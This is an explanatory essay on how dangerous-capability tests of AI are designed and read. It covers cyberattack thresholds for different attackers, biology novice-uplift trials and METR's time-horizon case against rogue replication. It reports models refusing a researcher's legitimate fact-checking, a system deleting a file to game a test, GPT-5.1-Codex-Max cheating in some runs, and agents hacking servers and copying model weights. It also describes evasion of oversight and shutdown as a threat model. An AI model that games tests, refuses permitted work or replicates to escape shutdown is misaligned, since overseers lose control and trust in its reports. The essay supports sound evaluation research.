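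Shah and colleagues are more optimistic about the gap. They assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities do not jump far when the inputs to them grow gradually, and they cite AI's record so far in support. They say that, in current practice, developers then set a safety buffer, either in months or in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. If AI speeds up AI research, more progress fits into each month, so a buffer in months protects less than it did. Continuity is a reasonable assumption given the evidence, but it concerns general capabilities, and a particular dangerous skill could still appear abruptly.

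### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish a list of the assumptions behind their evaluations, with a justification for each, leaving out anything that would help attackers. Outside experts would review the justifications, and for high-risk systems they would have to find it very probable that the assumptions hold. Development would stop if the evaluations revealed unacceptable danger, or if the list was missing or inadequate.

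They present this as a practical transparency measure, but the second condition for stopping is severe. By their own analysis, nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions for autonomous systems. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to halt any high-risk system whose safety case relied on those assumptions, however well it did on its tests. Some readers will think this is the right conclusion, and others will see it as an objection to the rule. A developer could also reply that its safety case relies on monitoring and containment as well as inability, though it would have to declare the assumptions behind those too.

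The requirement to state assumptions is easier to defend on its own, because it would give later users of a test much of the history that Bokulich and Parker want kept with data.

Anthropic now does some of this voluntarily. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument about misalignment as numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its "threat modeling is sufficient". The report also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal goes further, because it would let a regulator stop development when such a claim lacks adequate support.

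## A cyberattack test designed around one kind of attacker

Changing the attacker in a hacking test also changes which skills are worth testing, how hard the tasks should be, and how often a model must succeed before anyone acts. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) shows these effects in a step-by-step example. A decision maker must choose whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power or water network. Gekker, Segal and their two colleagues work at Pattern Labs (now Irregular), a company that tests AI systems for security risks. They offer their design steps as practitioners' advice and have not tested them experimentally.

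### From the decision to the threshold

Gekker and colleagues start with the decision the test will inform, because it limits every later design choice. In their example, experts study the results before anyone decides, so the test can produce detailed output instead of only a verdict. The decision maker also cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to write a nuclear scenario.

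The threat model and the risk scenario come next. The scenario adds details such as the target and the time frame. The decision maker wants to cover every kind of infrastructure but worries only about insiders, the developers who already work there. The assumption that the attacker is an insider has the largest effect on the rest of the design.

The evaluators then look for critical capabilities, the skills that would make a decisive difference to this attacker. These are usually a bottleneck, the hardest part of the work, or something that lets the attacker work at a much larger scale. An employed developer can already program and knows the site, so the evaluators don't need to test those skills or the ability to research the target from outside. The example therefore focuses on lateral movement (getting from one computer on a network to others) while still being able to run harmful code.

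The last step is to set the threshold. In the example, the system crosses it if its code can move through the network and cause damage 10% of the time against the security products that the jurisdiction requires. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that are convenient to measure, that correspond closely to the threat, and that experts can agree a result has crossed. Any argument about where to set the threshold should happen during the design, before there are results.

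The paper doesn't explain why the figure is 10% rather than 1% or 50%. That figure is reasonable for an employee who would lose access after one failed attempt, since the chance of damage is then also about 10%. It makes less sense for an attacker who can keep trying.

Amazon designed its release test for one of its own models around a similar attacker. According to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), the model crosses the threshold if it enables a non-expert to find and exploit valuable flaws beyond what public tools and research already allow. Amazon used automated benchmarks and expert red teams. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition exercises, the model did 7.5% better than its predecessor. That figure compares two models, so it can't show by itself whether a non-expert would do better with the model than with public tools.

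### Redoing the steps for other attackers

The table applies the same steps to two other purposes. The employee's column, except for its last row, follows Gekker and colleagues. The other two columns are illustrative examples.

| Step | Employee without security training | Skilled state team | AI agent with no user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release the system | Whether release adds to what the team has | What access to give the agent |
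| Starting point | Inside the network | Outside the network | Inside, with its own credentials |
| Skills that drop out | Programming, outside research | Routine tool use, most lateral movement | Explaining steps to a beginner, gaining entry |
| Skills that come in | Lateral movement | Finding unknown flaws, staying hidden for months | Long-range planning, recovering from mistakes, recruiting people |
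| Success that counts | Damage in 10% of attempts | Rare success on very hard tasks | A whole operation without help |
| Error to avoid most | Missing help with the one bottleneck | Missing a rare success | Trusting a model that held back |

A state team already has many of the skills that the employee lacks. Lateral movement, the focus of the original test, matters for the team only if AI makes it much faster or lets the team attack many targets at once. The test would also need to cover outside research and first entry, because the team doesn't work at the site. The one-year limit may also have to be dropped, since a state can prepare for longer.

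The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted in 2025 that in the near term only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations, because they have the money, training data and expertise. It expected most other groups to use or adapt publicly available models. A state with strong models of its own may gain little from one more public release, in which case the company might do better to ask how well it guards its weights than whether to release the model.

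For the team, the threshold has to be based on what the model adds to expert work. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) includes a suitable element, the ability to generate new or sophisticated attacks that a skilled human attacker would recognise as effective, and recommends testing it with practical hacking exercises. The tasks must be harder than those in the employee's test, but the model can succeed less often and still be dangerous, because experts can discard its failures. Success on routine tasks is much less worrying than it was for the employee, and an evaluator who treats the two cases alike will raise false alarms.

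Companies' safety policies often describe attackers too vaguely to support such choices. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compares the policies of twelve developers. For cyberattacks, Amazon's policy describes "a moderately skilled actor" and Google DeepMind's describes "well-resourced state actors", while others describe no attacker. The most specific description is in the policy of the company Magic: a talented computer science undergraduate working for three months with $1 million of computing.

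Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes that affect how the test should be run: technical sophistication with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For example, if the attacker could do some steps without help, evaluators can give the model hints for those steps, so that it doesn't fail at something the attacker would have done anyway. If the attacker is rich, a test run on a small budget may understate the danger. Zhang cites a UK AISI finding that success on cyber tasks rises with the amount of text a model is allowed to generate while working on them.

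### An agent that nobody directs

Like the employee, the agent in the table's last column starts inside the network with legitimate access, but the resemblance is limited. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which profiles an uncontrolled AI agent as a threat actor, points out that existing ways of describing attackers assume human motives, timescales and limits. An employee may hold back for fear of prison, and can work on only so many things at once. An evaluator can't assume that either constraint applies to an agent that runs in many copies.

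Acting alone also requires skills that cyber tests may leave out on purpose. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* sorts hacking skills into categories such as reconnaissance, tool development and staying hidden. It excludes planning and orchestration because they aren't specific to cybersecurity, though the company observes that weakness in them commonly holds AI systems back. It also leaves the use of human helpers and illicit purchases to other tests, such as those of autonomy. These boundaries are sensible for a list of cyber skills, but they mean that a model could score well in every category and still be unable to run an operation by itself.

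Scoring also has to change. Cybench can either give a model credit only for finishing a whole task, or split the task into sub-tasks and average the success rates. Gekker and colleagues consider the all-or-nothing score useful for an AI acting alone, and the sub-task score better suited to an AI that helps people, because those people can do the missing steps themselves.

The test environment is a harder problem, because evaluators often cut off internet access for safety, which makes the test unrealistic for people and agents who would have it. Restoring access is also dangerous. In July 2026, an OpenAI cyber evaluation reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

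No capability threshold can settle the agent's case by itself, because the danger also depends on how often the agent attempts harm:

expected successes = sessions × chance of an attempt per session × chance that an attempt succeeds

If the agent attempts an attack in one of every 100,000 sessions and succeeds 10% of the time, the decision maker should expect one successful attack in a million sessions. If nobody can estimate how often the agent would try, it is safer to assume that it will. False alarms may do less harm here than in the employee's case, since the decision maker can respond by reducing the agent's access instead of blocking the release.

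An experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, shows how one result can mean different things for human attackers and for an AI acting alone. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could break into deliberately vulnerable servers and set up working copies of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. This is directly relevant to what a person could do by deploying such an agent, though the servers had none of a real company's defences.

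The result is weaker evidence about Opus 4.6 escaping on its own initiative, because Opus 4.6 copied Qwen3.5, whose weights are public. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to obtain or recreate its own weights, and it might need much more hardware to run them. Air and colleagues acknowledge these barriers and expect them to fall. The barriers are already lower for open models. The small Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights and produced a working replica in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse.

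### Turning results into a level

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* gives a method for reducing test results to one number, which is what a decision maker usually wants. Evaluators sort tasks by difficulty, run each several times, and calculate the success rate at each level of difficulty. The rate is usually near 100% on the easiest tasks, falls over a middle range, and is near zero on the hardest. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the rate falls to a threshold fixed in advance, 10% in Irregular's example.

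Here is an invented set of results.

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 80% | 45% | 15% | 4% |

The model is at level 4 with a 10% cut-off, because that is the hardest level at which it succeeds at least 10% of the time, but only at level 2 with a 50% cut-off. Straight lines between the points would cross 10% at about level 4.5 and 50% at about level 2.9, so rounding down also hides how close the model is to level 3 with the 50% cut-off.

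The method works only if the difficulty levels reflect the skill each task requires. Cybench rates a task by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, but Gekker and colleagues point out that some cryptography challenges take a long time only because a computer has to try many possibilities. A model may also find an easier route than the designers intended. In one older debugging test, an AI system that had to produce output matching a file deleted the file, produced no output, and got a nearly perfect score.

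Irregular acknowledges that a single number loses information. For example, a 15% success rate could mean that the model solves every task 15% of the time, or that it solves 15% of the tasks every time and the rest never. In the first case, an attacker with one target benefits from trying again. In the second, trying again doesn't help, but an attacker who can choose among many targets will find some that the model can attack successfully every time.

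### Choosing the cut-off

How low the cut-off should be depends mainly on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At level 5 in the example, the employee who gets one attempt has a 4% chance of success, which is p. Five attempts raise the chance to 18%, and 100 attempts raise it to 98%. Evaluators call these figures pass@5 and pass@100, and Zhang asks which better reflects a given attacker's time and money. The formula overstates the danger if the first failure alerts the defenders, or if the attacker can't tell which attempt worked.

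The decision maker can also work backwards. If q is the highest chance of success that she will accept, the cut-off should be

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n)

If q = 10%, the cut-off is 10% for the employee, who gets a single attempt. For a state team that can make 100 attempts on a private copy of the target, it is about 0.1%. For the agent, the cut-off depends on how closely it is monitored. If its operators would shut it down after one failure, n may be close to 1, but if many copies run unwatched, n could be in the thousands. The decision maker may also set q much lower for an agent that she might not be able to stop.

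Low cut-offs require many attempts to test. If a model fails every attempt at some level, evaluators need five failures to be 95% confident that its true success rate is below 50%. They need 29 for 10%, 299 for 1%, and nearly 3,000 for 0.1%. A low cut-off can also leave the test without hard enough tasks. At 1%, the model in the example passes even level 5, so the evaluators know only that its level is at least 5 and must build harder tasks.

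A 50% cut-off works well for comparing models or tracking progress over time, because the curve is often steep there and a few lucky runs matter less. It also works for judging whether an attacker could rely on the model. It is a poor choice for ruling out danger from attackers who lose little when an attempt fails.

### Several routes to the same harm

A level for each skill still doesn't show whether a model makes an attack possible, because attackers can combine skills in different ways. Irregular treats each workable combination as a separate set of minimum requirements, and a model poses the risk if it meets any one set. For an AI agent attacking a large company's network, the ability to write deceptive emails is irrelevant by itself, but the risk "changes dramatically" if the agent also has even basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving through the network.

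An invented case shows why evaluators can't simply average the levels. Let E be the level at gaining entry and H the level at staying hidden, and suppose that an attack needs

(E ≥ 4 and H ≥ 2) or (E ≥ 2 and H ≥ 4)

A model with E = 4 and H = 2 makes the attack possible, but a model at level 3 in both skills has the same average and meets neither set. If the attacker is an employee who already has entry, the first set reduces to H ≥ 2, so the level-3 model makes the attack possible even though its test results haven't changed.

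The attacker also affects how the chances of success combine. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's risk modelling method to nine kinds of cyberattack and connects the techniques within an attack in three ways. With AND, the attacker needs all of them to succeed. With OR, any one is enough and the attacker can try them all. With CHOICE, any one is enough but the attacker can try only one. If two independent techniques each succeed 30% of the time, the chance of success is 9% with AND, 51% with OR and 30% with CHOICE. The same techniques may be connected by OR for a patient state team but by CHOICE for an employee who is likely to be noticed after one attempt.

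The nine attackers range from amateurs to the most capable state teams, and Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of AI on all of them from the same two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench (a set of real software flaws). They estimated that AI systems of October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine cases, but found no clear link between an attacker's skill and the size of the increase. For state espionage, expected damage fell, partly because the estimators thought the AI tools of the time would hinder experts.

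Murray and colleagues stress that these numbers are illustrative. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one case, ransomware attacks on small companies, and a language model playing the part of experts estimated the others. Where both made estimates, the humans estimated much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. The choice of benchmarks is also a weakness, because the largest increase from the AI of the time was for amateurs who send deceptive emails, and neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

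## Biological weapons tests built around a novice

Most biology tests assume that the attacker is a novice, someone with little laboratory training who wants to cause harm but doesn't know how. The worry is that an AI system will supply the missing knowledge by explaining methods, planning the work and diagnosing failures. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for biology in the company's policy if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm".

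Evaluators focus on novices because there are so many of them. Relatively few people have the training to work with viruses. If lack of knowledge is what stops everyone else, a model that supplies that knowledge could greatly increase the number of possible attackers.

### Uplift and marginal risk

An uplift study compares similar people with and without AI. If a share p₁ succeed with it and a share p₀ succeed without it, researchers can report the difference (p₁ − p₀), the ratio (p₁ / p₀) or the odds ratio. The comparison group normally has internet access, so that the measured uplift doesn't include the benefit of facts anyone could find with a search engine.

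Marginal risk is the additional danger a model creates compared with the tools people already have. High uplift doesn't always mean high marginal risk, because a model might help enormously with a step that never stopped anyone. Slight help can matter more if it is with the one step that stops nearly everyone. Existing tools also include earlier models, so once one capable model is freely available, the next adds little marginal risk. Each release in a series can therefore look harmless while the total danger grows.

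### Questions and written protocols

In the cheapest tests, the model answers questions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions on which people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. Models first beat that score in 2024, and the best later exceeded it by up to 60%.

Whether a model is "better than experts" depends on the test and on which experts it is compared with. On one of OpenAI's tests of hands-on know-how, every model beat the 80th-percentile PhD scientist (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus answers (80%). On another test, on repairing faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%.

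These tests leave out the novice, who has to ask useful questions and act on the answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people instead, recruiting ten from non-scientific backgrounds for written questions and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience for coding tasks. Scale Labs, which ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers, reports that novices with AI consistently outperformed an internet-only group and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. This is evidence of uplift only on computer-based tasks, and the results on written questions depend heavily on how ten people used the models.

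Writing a protocol, a step-by-step plan for an experiment, is closer to what a novice would have to do to make a biological weapon. AISI had non-experts write protocols for viral recovery (recreating a virus from genetic material), and compared those who used frontier models with a group that had only the internet. It scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. It has also checked selected protocols in a laboratory. The group with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9.

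Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p / (1 − p). If 20% of people succeed without AI, their odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175, and converting back to a probability gives 1.175 / 2.175, or 54%. The table repeats the calculation for three possible baselines.

| Success with internet only | Success with AI at 4.7 times the odds | Range at 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds | Times more likely to succeed |
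|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13–29% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 41–66% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 74–89% | 1.6 |

The Transformer article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described the result as "almost five times more likely", which is roughly right only if very few people succeed without AI. The baseline matters as much as the multiplier for estimating danger, since an increase from 5% to 20% still leaves most novices with an unworkable plan.

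### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience either to a group of 76 with internet access or to a group of 77 that also had the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

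The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

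Other results suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after they saw the low success rates, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

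In the laboratory trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. Although AISI's study measured something different, if AI had multiplied the odds of completion by 4.7, as it did there, about 25% of the trial's AI group would have completed the tasks, or 19 people instead of four. The trial's interval excludes an effect that large. It narrowly includes the low end of AISI's range, 2.8 times the odds, at which about 16% would have finished.

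### Why the novices failed

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text only describes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days or weeks to learn, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. The trial gives their view some support, because novices with only the internet did much better at growing cells than the researchers had expected.

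The models also made mistakes. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks to examine how they chose which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use, a step that requires no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Of those, 12 succeeded, so success at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

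The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, in which case the others would have done worse than 41% even with good advice. Still, the reanalysis changes what the trial implies about newer models, because better advice would have helped little if a lack of manual skill had been the only barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they think future trials could find more uplift. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

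Evidence also conflicts on whether using AI more helps. AISI says that in its internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for the task of growing cells. Neither comparison is randomised, since participants chose how much to use the model, and a keen participant may both ask more questions and work harder.

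### OpenAI's decision on GPT-5

A company may have to act before anyone can run a laboratory trial. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version of the model as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. OpenAI said the model was on the cusp of the threshold and that it acted mainly to prepare for future updates that might be more capable. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT Agent, released the previous month, was the first OpenAI product with this classification.

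The test scores alone don't explain the decision. OpenAI relied on written tests and an outside assessment by SecureBio, which found GPT-5 about as capable as o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not classed as High. In June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), the company's head of safety systems said he expected some of o3's successors to reach that level.

The evidence was too weak to show that novices could now make a weapon, but adequate for deciding to turn on safeguards. A simple rule shows why. Safeguards are worth having if

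p × B > C

where p is the chance that the model gives novices dangerous help, B is the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and C is their cost. Suppose B is 50 times C. Then the company should act whenever p is above 2%. A written test can't show that p is 90%, but when a model beats most experts on such tests, it is hard to argue that p is below 2%.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because the evidence can lag behind new models. One of the laboratory trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), says that the trial took four people more than a year and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The results appeared six months after GPT-5's release, and participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. The co-author advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and proposes running trials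 about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks are still informative.

### The case against caution

Even when safeguards work as intended, they also block legitimate scientists. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes using AI agents to check the facts in his review of the biosecurity literature. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, and he eventually checked the facts by hand. Such refusals will hinder research more as models become more useful to science.

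The trial also suggests that the danger was lower than most experts had believed based on the benchmarks, as its METR co-author acknowledges. If written tests regularly overstate what novices can do, a company that acts on them will keep restricting its models too early. If a model stays on the company's own servers, the company could instead release it first and tighten the safeguards if a trial reveals a problem. The co-author thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not for irreversible releases.

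The safeguards may also prevent less harm than their designers hope. AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. But the time its experts needed to defeat the biology safeguards rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two systems released six months apart, and a novice would probably need far longer.

These objections do not show that OpenAI was wrong to act in August 2025, when it had little evidence and the stakes were high, but they are stronger against keeping a precautionary classification indefinitely. A company that turned on safeguards without proof of danger should say what result would persuade it to relax them, so that reassuring evidence can change its decision.

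Other people may also mistake the precaution for a finding. Fortune wrote that ChatGPT Agent's High label means the model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI made a weaker claim about GPT-5, and the label can't serve as proof of uplift.

### From uplift to harm

None of these measures estimates real-world harm. The laboratory trial comes closest, but Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately. Even the few who completed the tasks therefore hadn't shown that they could carry out a whole project. On the other hand, a determined attacker might practise with AI for much longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate "worst-case frontier risk".

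In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. The risk could rise less than novices' success because novices account for only part of it. If a quarter of the risk came from them and rose in proportion to their success, the total would be 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 times the original. The forecasts were judgements rather than measurements, and the forecasters may not have reasoned this way.

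### Ladders and gates

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (August 2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses a gate and a ladder to illustrate how one model can change the danger from different actors by different amounts. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the expertise and resources the actor can use to reach it. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and AI may add others. The gap that remains is the actor's distance to harm.

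The table applies the picture to biology. Its entries are illustrative.

| Actor | Rungs already in place | Rungs AI might add | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Time, internet access | Explanations, plans, help with failures | Practical skill, materials, a laboratory |
| Trained expert | Knowledge and technique | Speed, help outside the expert's specialty | Materials, equipment, colleagues |
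| Well-equipped laboratory | Staff, equipment, many materials | New designs, faster analysis | Repeated physical testing |
| State programme | All of these, plus money and authority | Faster work on the hardest problems | Solutions that no one has found yet |

Results from a test built around the first row are weak evidence about the other rows. Novices often can't tell when a model is wrong, as Hong and colleagues point out, while experts can discard bad suggestions and ask better questions. A model might therefore fail to help novices in a laboratory but help experts a great deal. A model that is excellent at explaining basic techniques could instead help novices and give experts nothing new.

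CSIS describes an experiment in which researchers used AI models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. The project required experts, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so it did little to help novices, but it extended what laboratories that already had those resources could do.

The trial's METR co-author is more willing to generalize from its result, partly because models' scores in different fields tend to rise and fall together. That is a good reason to expect a generally weak model to be weak for experts too. It is less useful for judging a strong model, because what limits a user depends on the user as well as the model. The co-author agrees that experts need their own trials, which will be harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when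 the work is new, and research that could itself be dangerous needs stricter oversight.

Some newer tests don't involve a novice. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can recreate specialist biology software from limited public information. Some developers withhold details of such tools to limit misuse, and agents that can fill them in would weaken that protection.

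GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that assessments of AI and biology have concentrated on deliberate misuse. AI may also draw hobbyists and poorly resourced laboratories into more ambitious work, where they could cause accidents without intending harm. A test of whether AI helps an attacker doesn't measure that risk.

The CSIS picture has weaknesses of its own. It shows whether a harm is within an actor's reach, but not how many people would attempt it. The height of the gate also depends on how hard it is for that actor to reach, although the ladder already includes the actor's abilities, so an evaluator could count the same skill twice. It would be safer to give each harm one fixed height and let only the ladders differ.

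### An AI without a novice

Novice trials measure what a person and a model achieve together, so they can mislead about an AI acting alone. They may understate its abilities, because participants sometimes asked poor questions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. They may also overstate what it could do, because the participants did the physical work.

Automated laboratories could do some of that manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built and configured it, prepared and restocked its supplies, and handled some breakdowns. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no cells or animals. On SecureBio's test of automating a laboratory task with a robot, GPT-5 without its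 usual refusals scored 0.15, compared with 0.22 for people.

To find out what an AI could do in biology on its own, evaluators would have to test whether it can gain access to such a laboratory, or persuade or pay people to do the physical work. Novice trials do not test either ability, because the novice has already agreed to do the lab work.

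## One time-horizon figure used for several threats

Novice trials are weak evidence about what a model can do without human help. The best-known measure of that is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In November 2025, METR used one time-horizon figure to argue that OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk under two quite different threat models.

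### How METR computes a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives less weight to very long attempts than an ordinary average does. For tasks without reliable human times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

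AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve is S-shaped and falls from near 100% success on short tasks to near zero on long ones:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, P(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

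A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task. It doesn't mean that the agent can work unattended for two hours, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. It also doesn't cover everything a person can do in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained, a program can check the answers, and the people METR times know as little about the project as a new employee would.

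### The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessment

The model attempted 170 tasks, which ranged from software actions that take a person moments to open-ended problems in AI research. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes. GPT-5, which METR had assessed that August, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes.

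The gap between the two horizons shows how gradually the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Putting both into the formula gives a k of about 0.8. By that curve, the model would complete a 20-hour task about 16% of the time but reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more very short tasks.

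METR looked for ways it might have underestimated the model. Excluding seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. Reviewers also found that the model had cheated in 14 of 385 runs. METR had marked those runs as failures, and counting them as successes gave a horizon of about 3 hours 50 minutes. With both changes, the horizon was about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.

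METR then made a forecast, since both threats could arise inside OpenAI before it released a later model. In its GPT-5 report, METR had made a claim about further "incremental development", which it defined as a capability gain no larger than the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5. METR later recognised that this was close to circular, because the definition already assumed a limit on how much capability would grow. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it instead considered what OpenAI might build in the following six months.

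METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points. It assumed that OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model 60 days before the release, then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Other reasonable methods would give different answers, so METR adopted a ceiling of 20 hours. The forecast assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power.

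METR's tasks could not measure a horizon as long as that ceiling. To find their limit, METR imagined a composite agent that matched the best result any agent had achieved on each task. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR had two tasks that it thought would take a programmer more than 20 hours, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early version of it failed all ten attempts at them.

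### From one ceiling to two conclusions

One of the two threats was the automation of AI research, which METR defined as AI speeding up researchers more than tenfold or otherwise causing a rapid intelligence explosion. The other was rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire and keep the resources to run independently of humans while evading shutdown. METR treats both as precursors to an AI takeover and concluded that models with horizons below 20 hours were unlikely to make either possible.

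Both conclusions start from the observation that agents do better on tests than in messier settings. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers gained little or no productivity from AI, even though agents then had time horizons of about an hour. METR therefore treated the test result as a rough upper bound on what agents could do in practice.

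The rest of the argument about research depends on how long it takes to check an AI's work. Suppose engineers must spend a share r of the original working time reviewing and correcting what the AI wrote. Even if the AI writes instantly, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/r. METR thought r was above 10% in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require agents that need almost no oversight. Agents that fail half of their 20-hour tasks need much more oversight than that.

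For rogue replication, METR's reason was that an agent hiding from the police and fraud investigators must carry out complicated operations reliably while people try to stop it. METR expected this to take much more reliability than the models would have.

So the 20-hour ceiling supports each conclusion only if a further assumption holds, and either assumption can fail without the other. The argument about checking is weaker wherever a computer can check the result, such as when researchers try to make a training program run faster. The argument about opposition depends on how hard anyone is looking, and the small open model that copied itself in Palisade Research's experiment faced none of a real company's defences.

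### What OpenAI vouched for and what METR left out

METR also relied on statements from OpenAI, which it did not verify and assumed to be true:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The capabilities that METR measured fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI knew of no evidence that would contradict the main results.
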